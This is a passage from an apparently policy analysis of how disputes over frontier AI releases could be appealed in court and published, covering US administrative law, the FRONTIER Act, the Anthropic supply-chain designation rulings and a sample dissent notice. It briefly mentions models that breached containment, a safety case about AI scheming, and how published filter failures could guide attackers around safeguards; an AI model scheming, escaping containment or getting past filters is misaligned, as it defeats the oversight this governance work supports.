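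A slow appeal can make winning less useful to either side, because the model may become obsolete if the block stands or cause harm if it stays in use. Short deadlines would help with both problems, as would rulings that also apply to later models. Unless the Secretary specifies otherwise, an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. An appeal body could similarly apply its rulings on evidence to later safety cases. If it ruled that a trial with eight participants couldn't support a claim about amateurs and biological weapons, the developer would need a better trial for its next safety case, whatever had happened to the disputed model.

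## What courts will and will not decide

A judge can review an official's decision about an AI model even if nobody has designed an appeal process for it, but usually won't settle the technical question. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which covers most federal agencies, American courts check whether the agency read the law correctly, followed the required steps and had sensible reasons. A court can therefore cancel an order against a dangerous model because the official explained it badly, or uphold a well-reasoned order against a harmless one.

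How closely a judge reviews a decision depends on the question. Suppose the Secretary of Commerce uses the FRONTIER Act to suspend a model because the developer's biology trial had only eight participants. The judge decides independently whether the danger counts as "imminent", because that is a question of law. Whether eight participants are too few is a technical judgment, so the judge asks only whether the Secretary's view was reasonable.

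### Who decides what a statute means

Until 2024, agencies had an advantage on questions of law too. In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's view that a "source" of air pollution could mean a whole plant, not only each piece of equipment that emits something. The Court also set a general rule that if a statute was ambiguous, judges should accept any reasonable reading by the agency that administered it.

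*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the *Chevron* rule. Fishing companies had objected to paying for government observers on their herring boats, and the statute was unclear on whether they could be made to pay. The Court held that judges must find the best reading of a statute themselves, though they can still give weight to an agency's reading if it is careful and consistent. Under *Chevron*, a Secretary's reasonable reading of "imminent" would probably have prevailed even if a judge preferred another.

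Congress can still give an agency the job of defining a term. The Court's example is a nuclear law that requires companies to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard" and tells the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define that phrase by regulation. Flexible words such as "reasonable" and "appropriate" also leave an agency some choice.

Government lawyers have another argument for deference. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that treats some kits of gun parts as firearms, because the rule was lawful for at least some kits. *Update on VanDerStok “Deference”* (2025), a Yale Journal on Regulation post, calls this standard "impossibly deferential" and reports that the government has begun to press for it in other cases. The standard would help an agency defend a general rule, such as the licensing rules for outside reviewers. It would help less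 with an order against one model, because that order has no other applications that a court could use to uphold it.

### How judges check technical judgment

The main test for everything else is whether a decision is "arbitrary and capricious", and the leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1981 a federal agency dropped a rule requiring new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. Carmakers had planned to install belts that people could easily detach, so the agency doubted that the rule would save many lives. The Supreme Court found that reasoning inadequate because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. A decision fails this test if the agency relied on factors Congress didn't intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible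 to be a product of expertise.

Courts also judge an agency's decision on the reasons it gave at the time. If the Secretary suspended a model without considering a block on its biology answers alone, which the FRONTIER Act allows, a developer could compare the omission to regulators' failure to consider an airbags-only rule in *State Farm*. Government lawyers couldn't fix the omission by offering a new reason in court.

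Judges are most cautious about overruling predictions that science can't yet test. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), environmental groups challenged an NRC rule telling licensing boards to assume that buried nuclear waste would have no significant effect on the environment, which nobody could know. The Court upheld the rule because the commission had openly discussed the uncertainty and its prediction fell within its expertise. Forecasts of what an AI model might let someone do are similar, so a Secretary who admits the uncertainty is in a stronger position than one who claims to be sure.

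*Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989) involved a disagreement between experts. The Army Corps of Engineers was building a dam in Oregon when new documents, including a memo by state biologists, suggested that it would harm fish more than expected. The Corps consulted its own specialists and outside experts, who found the new information unimportant. The Court sided with the Corps because an agency may rely on the "reasonable opinions of its own qualified experts" even if a judge finds the other side more persuasive. So an IVO that disagrees with the Commerce Department's scientists would probably lose in court if the department had taken its objection seriously.

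In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court voted five to four to put an EPA plan on hold because the agency had probably failed to give a reasoned answer to an objection. The plan limited ozone-forming pollution in 23 states. During the comment period, critics warned that some states might drop out and asked whether the limits would still make sense for the rest. Courts later blocked the plan's legal basis for 12 of the states. The dissenters thought the agency's method plainly didn't depend on the number of states, and they may have been right. But the EPA could have avoided the problem with a clear paragraph of explanation.

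In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), makers of flavored e-cigarette liquids argued that the FDA had changed which studies it wanted after they applied. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument because the agency's earlier guidance had never promised to accept weaker evidence. An agency that changes its position must acknowledge the change, give good reasons and consider people who relied on the old position. An AI developer whose eight-person trial satisfied the government last year therefore can't assume that a similar trial will be enough again, but the developer can demand an explanation if the government changes its position.

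*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned a planned railway to carry crude oil out of eastern Utah. A lower court had faulted the government's environmental study, which ran to about 3,600 pages, for including too little about the drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. The Supreme Court reversed and warned judges not to micromanage how far a study should go. Government lawyers will cite the case when defending decisions under a law that requires a finding of danger, but it may not apply fully there, because the statute in *Seven County* requires agencies to study environmental effects without requiring any particular result.

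### Emergency contraception

The *Tummino* litigation is the best-known case in which a court reversed officials who had overruled the FDA's scientists. In 2001 health groups petitioned the agency to let people buy the emergency contraceptive Plan B without a prescription. In December 2003 the agency's outside advisers voted 23 to 4 in favor, and the review staff agreed. In May 2004 the acting head of the drug center refused, saying there was too little data on girls under 16.

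The Government Accountability Office later found that the process had been unusual. The officials who would normally have signed the decision disagreed with it, and some staff said senior managers had decided before the reviews were finished. The reasoning was also new, because the FDA had usually been willing to apply findings about older teenagers to younger ones. The plaintiffs persuaded Judge Edward Korman that there were strong signs of bad faith, which let them question officials under oath. In 2009 Korman ordered the FDA to make the drug available to 17-year-olds and reconsider the rest of the petition.

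By 2011 the FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, was ready to approve a one-pill version for all ages. Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary, ordered her to refuse, arguing that about a tenth of girls can become pregnant by age 11 and that the company's studies hadn't covered girls that young. Days later the FDA rejected the petition. In April 2013 Korman called the secretary's action "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified, and contrary to agency precedent" and ordered the FDA to lift the age limits. The government appealed, then dropped the appeal in June and approved the one-pill version for everyone, 12 years after the petition was filed.

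The scientists' disagreement was only part of what won the case. It showed that the FDA's leaders had departed from the agency's normal practice, and other evidence suggested why. A court might have accepted Sebelius's point about 11-year-olds from an agency that had always insisted on data for every age group. The remedy was also unusual, since judges normally send a flawed decision back to the agency, which may then reach the same result with better reasons.

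### When a dissent helps in court

A recorded dissent helps a challenger most when the agency never answered it. A specific written objection proves that the agency knew about a problem, so if it doesn't respond, it appears to have ignored an important aspect of that problem. If the agency gave a reasonable answer, the dissent often helps the government by showing that officials heard the other side.

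The Supreme Court also held, in *National Association of Home Builders v. Defenders of Wildlife* (2007), that senior agency officials may overrule local staff before the agency makes a final decision. Local federal staff had worried that giving Arizona control over certain water pollution permits would harm endangered species, and their superiors overruled them.

*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) shows that an official can lawfully overrule expert staff and still lose in court for giving a false reason. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross decided to add a citizenship question to the census against the advice of the Census Bureau's experts. They had warned that it would discourage some households from responding and that other government records would give better data. Five justices held that Ross could reasonably choose differently, because each option involved uncertainty and Congress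 had given him the choice. A different majority then set the decision aside because the official reason, that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights law, was "contrived".

Judges may never see an internal dissent. They normally review only the material the agency considered, and agencies often withhold internal advice as privileged unless there are strong signs of bad faith. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff who object to a draft can attach their reasons to the document, which makes the objection harder to leave out of the court record. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary for AI Security could give the Secretary the required advice orally. In a hearing, the Secretary must hand over the information "relied" on, which might not include advice the Secretary rejected. Requiring the Under Secretary's advice to be written down and included in the court record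 would close this gap.

### Why refusals to act are hard to challenge

Courts are much less willing to review an agency's decision not to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row asked the FDA to stop states from executing people with drugs it had never approved for that purpose. The FDA declined. The Supreme Court ruled that judges should normally not review an agency's refusal to enforce a law, because the agency has to choose where to spend limited resources and doesn't use its power against anyone when it declines to act.

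Congress can override that presumption by telling the agency what it must do. In 2013 a federal appeals court made the FDA block imports of an unapproved execution drug because the statute said such drugs "shall be refused admission". The FRONTIER Act says the Secretary "may" issue an emergency order, so if an IVO referred a model as an imminent danger and got no response, a court might refuse to review the inaction.

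The IVO would also need standing, which means that the challenged decision must have caused it a concrete injury that a court could remedy, and disagreeing with the decision doesn't count as one. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously turned away doctors who objected to the FDA's looser rules for the abortion drug mifepristone, partly because they didn't prescribe it and the rules required nothing of them. An IVO whose warning the Secretary had ignored would be in much the same position. Ellis Unger, the official who thought the FDA should have refused to approve eteplirsen, was in that position too, and no one had the job of suing on patients' behalf.

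Members of the public may have a better claim, but standing law is poorly suited to small chances of huge disasters. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington let an environmental group challenge a rule on an ozone-destroying pesticide after its expert estimated that the rule would give two to four of its nearly 500,000 members skin cancer. If a model had a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing 1,000 Americans, the expected number of deaths in a group that size over 80 years would be about 0.0001 (0.000001 × 1,000 × 80 × 500,000 ÷ 340 million). If a model had a 1 percent chance overall of killing a million Americans, the expected number would be about 15, but a judge could still object that the deaths probably won't happen.

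A reviewer's allies have two remaining routes. First, anyone can petition an agency to write a regulation, and courts will review a refusal, though with deference to the agency. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court reviewed the EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. Massachusetts had standing because rising seas were taking its coastline. Second, Congress could require the Secretary to publish an answer to each referral, though the Secretary would still be free to answer no. Courts can order an official to take a specific step that the law requires, and they have sometimes let people sue because the government withheld information it had to make public.

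### Two rulings on one designation

In 2026 two courts reviewed the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and reached opposite results. Anthropic's contracts barred using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted the right to use them for all lawful purposes. On February 27, after Anthropic refused, President Trump told every agency to stop using its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the designation. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that Anthropic was a risk under two statutes, each with its own process for judicial review.

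Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on August 27 in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government, two to one, on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| Question | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts? | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
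| What conduct? | Sabotage, maliciously adding functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a system |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No, because the law covers covert acts and Anthropic had stated its terms openly | Yes, whatever its motive |
| Was there enough evidence? | No | Yes, "ample support" |
| Did Anthropic get fair notice? | No, it should have had a chance to respond first | Yes, it had prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision afterward |
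| Was the designation punishment for speech? | Yes | No, it followed from refusing a contract term |

The difference in wording explains part of the split. The government stressed it too, arguing that the two designations were "distinct agency actions" (MLex, *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026). But the last two rows concern the Constitution and largely the same events, so the judges did disagree on those points.

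Both courts accepted that they owed the Pentagon deference on national security, but they interpreted the statute themselves. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, reports that the majority read "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, with no bad motive required. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped some government users' requests, so on that reading the main question left was how worried the Pentagon should be, and courts defer most on that kind of question. Lin read her statute to require a risk of covert sabotage, and she found no articulable reason to suspect it "even according maximum deference". Deference therefore mattered less than the definition, which each court had settled before it considered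 the evidence.

According to CCIA, Judge Karen Henderson's dissent concluded that Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. The majority answered that the law covers what a company does, whatever its reasons. That is a fair reading of "any person", but it is less consistent with a list that begins with sabotage.

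Lin's ruling also shows what a judge can check without technical training. Pentagon regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, who was negotiating the disputed contract. The law required the Pentagon to explain to Congress why milder measures wouldn't work, and six identical notices didn't do so. Michael's memo was dated one business day after Hegseth's public order. Two weeks later he warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation. He dropped that claim within a week, and Anthropic turned out to have no access to its models once they were running on national security systems. The day after the Pentagon finalized the designation, he had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

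An article in Just Security proposes similar checks for any security rationale, including whether the penalty fits the risk the law addresses and whether the record supports the stated reason. Gibson Dunn (2026), a law firm representing 149 former judges, argued that ordinary judicial review has no exception for national security. The D.C. Circuit majority didn't need such an exception to rule for the Pentagon because it considered the evidence sufficient. That evidence included a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation then under way.

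The designation under the second statute also stayed in force throughout the case. In April the judges refused to suspend it, describing Anthropic's stake as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to MLex's *Anthropic denied emergency stay of DoD supply chain risk designation* (2026). Henderson was on that panel but later found the designation unlawful. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that at the May hearing Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, who later formed the majority, questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all.

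These rulings may not last. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the law's legislative history contradicts the majority's dictionary definitions. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) calls a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Full-court rehearings are rare, though, and we can't tell from three successes how many similar requests failed.

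The case is also imperfect evidence of how courts would treat a safety order. The government was choosing its own suppliers, and it has more freedom to do that than to restrict what a company may sell to everyone else.

### The FRONTIER Act in court

The House of Representatives bill would send every challenge to an emergency order to the federal district court in Washington, with appeals to the same appeals court that ruled on Anthropic's designation. This would prevent two courts from reaching opposite results on the same order, but challengers would lose the chance to get a separate ruling from a court elsewhere, as Anthropic did in California.

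The bill would bar courts from reviewing or pausing a provisional order until the Secretary replaced it with a final one. If the Secretary let the order lapse after 45 days, apparently no judge would rule on it. The bill makes an exception for claims that the emergency section, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. That exception may not cover a claim like the one Anthropic won in California, that officials used a lawful power to punish a critic, because such a claim challenges a particular order. The developer might then have to wait out the suspension. Letting developers sue immediately for retaliation would protect them with little risk to safety, since a judge could quickly dismiss a weak claim.

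A judge hearing a challenge to a final order must set a schedule within 10 days of the lawsuit's filing and move as fast as possible. Suing doesn't suspend the order. Courts can ordinarily pause a government decision if the challenger will probably win and would otherwise suffer serious harm. Under this bill, a judge could pause a final order "only if" the court determines that it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Taken literally, that rule would require a developer to win before it could get any relief.

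The dispute over Anthropic's designation suggests how long court review might take. The appeals court agreed to expedite the case but still took 200 days from the first filing to rule. A final order under the FRONTIER Act would last 90 days, so a ruling on day 200 would come during its second renewal. The bill would also require an expedited appeal after the district court's ruling. If an order expires before the courts finish, they may have nothing left to decide, although judges sometimes rule anyway when a short-lived dispute is likely to recur.

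Even if the developer wins, the order restricting its model might stay in force. Lin noted that in *Hesai*, another designation case, the appeals court found procedural errors but left the designation in place while the Pentagon reconsidered it. Judges weigh how serious the mistake was against the disruption of canceling the decision when they choose whether to cancel it or leave it in place for the agency to fix. If the Secretary had forgotten to consider a narrower restriction on a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, many judges would leave the order in force for a while. That seems right when the mistake is in the explanation and the danger may be real.

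### Who would define "imminent catastrophic risk"

The bill defines the phrase as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which leaves the difficult word undefined. The Secretary would apply the definition first, but after *Loper Bright* the courts would make the final decision on its meaning. The bill's instructions to write regulations don't cover this definition, so the Secretary couldn't claim that Congress had delegated the power to define it.

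A judge might borrow from hazardous waste law, which lets people sue over waste that may present an "imminent and substantial endangerment". In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), the Supreme Court explained that the threat must exist now, although its effects may come later. That precedent would help a Secretary who wanted to treat any model with a dangerous ability as an imminent risk. A developer could reasonably argue for a narrower meaning of "imminent", and the Anthropic litigation shows how much can depend on which meaning the court adopts.

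After the court had settled the meaning, the Secretary would have wide freedom to decide whether a particular model met it. That finding would be a prediction about new technology, the kind of judgment to which courts defer under *Baltimore Gas*. The bill's one useful constraint is that if the Secretary has published methods for judging these risks, the department must apply them in a written technical assessment before making the finding. A developer could then point to any step the department had skipped. But the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish any methods, so a Secretary could avoid the constraint by leaving them unwritten.

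Congress could solve much of this with a device the Supreme Court noted in nuclear law. It could tell the department to define "imminent" by regulation, perhaps with a time period and a minimum probability, and require it to publish its methods within a year. Developers and reviewers could comment on the definition before it was applied to any particular model. Judges would then mostly check whether the department had followed its own rule. But this would give more power to the officials whose orders the courts are supposed to review.

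## Publishing the objection and the dissent

Judges often rule without seeing the internal objections to a decision, and the public usually knows even less. Whoever designs a procedure for frontier AI has to decide whether to publish the objection, the developer's reply, the ruling and the vote. Each can mislead on its own. An objection without the reply may look stronger than it is, and readers of a ruling can't tell whether the decision-maker answered the objection unless they can read the objection too.

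Publishing the objection and the dissent before a release gives other people a chance to influence the decision, while publishing them afterward mostly helps customers and governments decide how far to trust the developer. A dissenter may sign or stay anonymous. It also matters who controls the redactions, because a developer can sometimes remove an objection's point by deleting a few words.

### What the FDA publishes

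A 2007 amendment to US drug law requires the FDA to publish its file on a drug with a new active ingredient within 30 days of approval. The file must describe disagreements within the review team and how the agency resolved them. If a division or office director disagrees with the summary of the reviews, the file also includes the director's separate review. Managers can't alter a reviewer's scientific review once it is final. The agency lists the employees who took part in the decision and consented to be named.

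The FDA's files appear only after its decision, and the agency used to keep its rejection letters, called complete response letters, confidential unless it later approved the drug. Companies could therefore describe a rejection largely as they liked. According to HMP Global Learning Network, a 2015 FDA analysis of 61 letters found that companies' public statements left out 85 percent of the agency's concerns about safety and effectiveness. When the agency had asked for a new trial, companies failed to mention it 40 percent of the time. Seven of the letters reported more deaths among patients who took the drug, and only one company's press release mentioned this.

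In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 rejection letters. *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* (Eglovitch, 2025) points out that they all concerned drugs the agency later approved, and that most were already public in the approval files. That September the FDA released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones soon after sending them. The agency's own staff make the redactions, which BioSpace called heavy in *FDA Drops Another Cache of Heavily Redacted Rejection Letters*.

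The new policy was easy to suspend. In April 2026 the FDA paused it after an unnamed drug company filed a petition asking the agency to involve companies more and redact all their confidential information. Fierce Biotech (2026) reported that the agency posted 14 more letters on July 10, days after confirming the pause. The FDA has proposed a rule to strengthen the policy, and its commissioner at the time asked Congress to authorize the releases explicitly. A frontier developer that promises to publish objections could suspend its policy just as easily, which is a reason to put the duty in a law or a contract.

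The 2007 law covers only approvals, and a rejection letter usually won't reveal that a reviewer wanted to approve the drug, because it states the agency's position. If AI regulators copied the law, the public would learn about objections that a leader overrode to allow a release but not about cases where a leader was stricter than the staff. That gap matters less for safety, but it would make excessive caution hard to detect.

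### Signed statements at the transport board

Members of the National Transportation Safety Board vote on the probable cause of an accident, and any member can add a signed statement to the report. Federal records law requires every agency headed by several members to make each member's final votes public.

Colgan Air Flight 3407 crashed near Buffalo in February 2009, killing 50 people, after the captain responded wrongly to a stall warning. The National Transportation Safety Board found that fatigue had probably impaired the pilots but could not determine how much it had contributed. Its chairman, Deborah Hersman, wanted to list fatigue as a contributing factor, but two other members, Christopher Hart and Robert Sumwalt, thought the evidence was insufficient. Because the members published their views, readers can see that they agreed the pilots were tired but disagreed about whether fatigue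 helped cause the crash.

The board of an AI company could publish its votes on unresolved objections in the same way. But the transport board's members don't work for the airline, and they write after the accident, when the details are less likely to help someone cause harm. A company director who publishes a dissent before a release may lower the company's value, and the other directors may replace that person in response.

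### What the FRONTIER Act would keep private

The House of Representatives bill would require the largest developers to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of each regular IVO report within 30 days of receiving it. The public would therefore learn of the original objection, but much of what happens afterward could stay private.

| Document | Who must receive it | Must anyone publish it? |
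|---|---|---|
| The IVO's regular report | The developer and the Under Secretary | Yes, redacted, within 30 days |
| The developer's answer | The IVO | No |
| The IVO's opinion on the answer | The developer, which passes it to the Under Secretary | No |
| A supplemental report, such as one withdrawing a favorable finding | The developer and the Under Secretary | No |
| The IVO's warning of an imminent catastrophe | The Secretary of Commerce | No |
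| A provisional emergency order | The developer and four committees of Congress | No |
| A final order, a renewal, or a decision to lift an order | The developer and the same committees | Yes, redacted |

The bill does not require the IVO's opinion on the developer's answer to be published, because the publication clause covers only the regular reports. The government receives the opinion in a later report from the developer, as part of a "summary of the key findings". The bill exempts "assessment reports, summaries, and supporting materials" from the Freedom of Information Act. A requester could argue that the opinion is none of these, but that argument would probably fail because another clause describes the developer's later report as an assessment report too.

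The exemption allows the government to withhold the opinion but doesn't forbid releasing it. The developer could also publish it, and so could the IVO unless its contract prevented this. The bill requires confidentiality terms to be narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, which might leave an IVO free to announce that it considers the answer inadequate. But the developer chooses and pays the IVO, so few IVOs would want to test whether they have that freedom.

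In the earlier example, the IVO reports on March 1, 2028, and calls the developer's answer inadequate on March 22. The developer has to publish the original report by March 31. The IVO would presumably repeat its complaint in its next regular report, but that could arrive as late as September 1 and reach the public on October 1, more than six months after the adverse opinion. Congress could avoid this gap by requiring the developer to publish its answer and the IVO's opinion along with the original report. Both documents would exist by day 21, so the report would not be delayed.

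The rule on supplemental reports may be a more serious problem. An IVO must write one if it decides that an earlier favorable finding is no longer valid, but the developer doesn't have to publish it. Customers could keep reading the favorable report on the developer's website after the IVO had changed its mind.

The developer would also control the redactions. It could delete text only as far as reasonably necessary to protect six interests, including trade secrets, public safety and its own "risk-prevention mechanisms", and it would have to describe and justify what it removed. The exemption for risk-prevention mechanisms is a problem because an IVO's job is to assess them. A developer could claim that any detailed criticism of a filter reveals how the filter works.

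The Under Secretary, the Attorney General and participating state attorneys general could ask for a review of a redaction, and the Under Secretary would have to decide the review within 30 days. An IVO couldn't request a review directly, but it could refer "any violation" of the section to the Attorney General, and an excessive redaction would be a violation.

Another weakness is that the bill has no specific rule about slanted summaries of an IVO's findings, though it penalizes knowingly false statements in a developer's report on a new model and misrepresentations in its answer to the government. The 2015 FDA analysis suggests many companies would write slanted summaries. Having the IVO write the summary would be a simple fix.

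If the Secretary issued a provisional order, customers would notice that the model had disappeared, but the government wouldn't have to publish the order. Committees of Congress would receive a copy within three days. If the Secretary ignored an IVO's warning, the bill wouldn't require anyone to tell Congress about the warning.

### Confidentiality in the EU's scientific panel

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (European Commission, 2025) sets the rules for the panel of 60 experts who advise on the EU's AI Act. The panel's secretariat must publish the members' names and declarations of interest, the panel's rules of procedure, and its opinions. The secretariat can withhold an opinion if publication would disclose trade secrets, confidential business information or "strategic interests of the Union". The last exception is vague, and the regulation doesn't require the secretariat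 to publish a redacted version instead. The AI Office, which receives the panel's advice, helps to run the secretariat, so it has some influence over whether the public sees advice the office would rather not follow.

It is unclear whether the panel's alerts about dangerous models count as opinions. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) lists alerting the AI Office among the panel's tasks, which supports publishing the alerts, but the regulation often treats alerts separately from the panel's other work. The regulation fills one gap in the AI Act by requiring the AI Office to decide whether to act within two weeks of receiving a complete alert, but the office still doesn't have to explain a refusal.

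Panel members sign a confidentiality declaration, and the Commission can dismiss anyone who breaks it. When the Commission obtains a developer's documents at the panel's request, only the member leading the task and up to two contributors may see them. An alert needs a majority of all members, so 57 of the 60 might have to vote without having read that evidence. The restriction protects a developer's secrets well, but also gives a skeptical member a good reason to vote no.

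The regulation doesn't provide for minority views. If 30 members voted for an alert, it would fail by one vote, and nobody would have to publish that half the panel had wanted it. The panel could correct this in its own rules of procedure. The law that governs the European Food Safety Authority sets a European precedent by requiring it to publish minority opinions along with those of its scientific panels.

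The panel is new, so there is little practice to judge. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes a meeting on November 23, 2026, where members discussed the scope of their first projects. They had already contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had breached containment. The account includes no votes or individual views, which is reasonable for a planning meeting but would be much less so for a decision on an alert.

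### How publicity changes behavior

The best evidence about publicity and expert disagreement comes from central banks. In 1993 the US Federal Reserve agreed to release transcripts of its interest-rate committee's meetings after a delay. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found that members then became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) analyzed the language of the same transcripts and found that publicity made less experienced members prepare better but also conform more. Its measure of influence suggested that the better preparation mattered more.

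These studies concern publishing discussions. Publishing only votes and signed final statements leaves people free to think aloud and change their minds beforehand. Petra Gerlach-Kristen (2004) found that split votes at the Bank of England, which publishes how each member voted, helped predict later changes in interest rates. A published minority vote on an AI release might similarly warn customers that the decision was close.

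Committee members may also copy each other. FDA advisers used to vote in turn, which let the first few influence the rest. In 2007 the agency switched to simultaneous voting, and each member's name, vote and reasons now go on the record afterward. A company's safety panel could easily do the same.

Signing may discourage people from reviewing at all. In a randomized trial published by Susan van Rooyen and colleagues in 2010, the medical journal *BMJ* told some of its reviewers that it might post their signed reviews online. Their reviews were about as good as the other reviewers' but took 25 minutes longer to write. More than half (55 percent) of the people the journal asked to take part declined, although some of them probably had other reasons. Frontier AI has few qualified reviewers, so losing a similar share would be a serious problem.

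Publicity can protect dissenters, because an employer finds it harder to deny that someone raised a concern and has to explain any later dismissal. It also identifies them to potential employers. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, an employee could reasonably worry more about being identified. An employee could therefore give their name to an ombudsman, who would confirm their role and publish the dissent anonymously. This works poorly in a team of four, where everyone will guess who wrote it.

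Outsiders use published disagreements. In July 2021, a month after the FDA approved aducanumab, the Cleveland Clinic decided not to offer it, citing the drug's safety and effectiveness data. By then anyone could read the advisory committee's vote and the statisticians' objections, though the hospital's own experts might have reached the same conclusion without them. The law firm Debevoise's briefing *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026) warns drug companies that investors can now compare company statements with the FDA's letters and cite the differences in lawsuits. An AI company with public shareholders would have the same reason to describe a reviewer's objections accurately.

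Publicity could plausibly discourage developers from sharing safety cases. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's scheming safety case could list 20 defeaters only because DeepMind had published it, while companies that published nothing avoided that criticism. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the reviewers called DeepMind's argument unusually explicit and urged every frontier developer to publish its own safety case. If all of them did, candor would no longer put one company at a disadvantage. But developers probably won't all publish voluntarily. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites an index on which AI developers averaged 40 out of 100 for transparency in 2025, with the leading companies scoring lower than the year before.

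There is less evidence that publicity rewards showy dissent. The Federal Reserve study found that publicity produced too little disagreement, but an outside reviewer seeking attention may behave differently from a central banker. Publishing only the objections a reviewer raised before the decision, with the developer's reply beside them, can discourage grandstanding. A later note could also record which side the evidence supported, so that reviewers who are repeatedly wrong lose credibility.

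The most serious risk of publishing an objection is that it will help an attacker. A precise account of how a filter fails amounts to instructions for getting past it, and even a vague warning can show criminals which model to try. Publishing before release mostly avoids this, because outsiders can't yet use the model, but it reveals the company's launch plans to competitors. A reasonable compromise is to give the full objection to the decision-maker before release and publish a short notice on the day of release. If the objection exposes a weakness that the developer is still fixing, the notice could leave out that part until a set date.

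Vishwarupe and colleagues propose rules for conference papers that would also suit such a notice. When evidence is too sensitive to publish, independent reviewers would examine it in confidence. The public would get a summary of the methods and results, the reasons for the redactions, and a statement of what the reviewers could see. If the authors can't share the evidence even in confidence, they would not be allowed to use it to justify a release.

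### A model dissent notice

In this invented example, Northfield Labs is about to release a model called Heron 4. Calder Review, an outside reviewer, objects to the eight-person trial supporting one of Northfield's safety claims.

| Dissent notice | Heron 4, published May 4, 2027 |
|---|---|
| Release | Northfield is opening Heron 4 to customers through an interface today. It is not publishing the weights. |
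| Disputed claim | "Heron 4 gives a person without laboratory training no material help in making a biological weapon." |
| Objection | Northfield hasn't shown this. Its trial had eight participants, who each had one afternoon. Calder has not concluded that the model is dangerous. |
| Type of dispute | Facts. Both sides agree on how much help would be "material". |
| Severity | The potential harm is very high, and the claim depends mainly on this trial. |
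| Calder's confidence | High that the trial is too small. Calder has no firm view on what a larger trial would find. |
| What would close the objection | A trial with at least 60 participants over four weeks, using a plan that both sides approve in advance. |
| Northfield's reply | "Our participants did no better than people using a search engine, and our filters block the most dangerous requests. We will complete a larger trial by August 2." |
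| Ruling | Northfield's board safety committee voted 3 to 2 on April 28 to allow the release with stricter biology filters. The majority thought the filters would keep the risk low during the trial. |
| Dissenting directors | R. Osei and L. Marchetti would have waited, because nobody outside Northfield has tested the stricter filters. |
| If the deadline passes | Northfield will suspend answers to advanced biology questions on August 3 until the committee votes again. |
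| Withheld | The laboratory tasks, Calder's test questions and the filter design. Calder agrees that these omissions don't change the meaning of its objection. |
| Signed | A. Lindqvist, lead reviewer, Calder Review. A second reviewer agrees but asked Calder not to publish their name. A third considers the trial adequate. |

The notice gives the size and length of the trial because customers can use them to judge the claim, and they wouldn't help anyone make a weapon. It leaves out the laboratory tasks because a list of them would show which steps Northfield thinks amateurs find hardest. If Calder had found a way past the filters, the notice would mention only that a safeguard had failed a test and that Northfield had to fix it by a given date.

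Northfield writes its own reply but can't edit the objection, and Calder can't edit the reply. Before publication, a biosecurity specialist who hasn't worked on the case should try to work out the missing details from the draft notice and public papers. If the specialist succeeds, Calder and Northfield should make the wording less specific and have someone else try.
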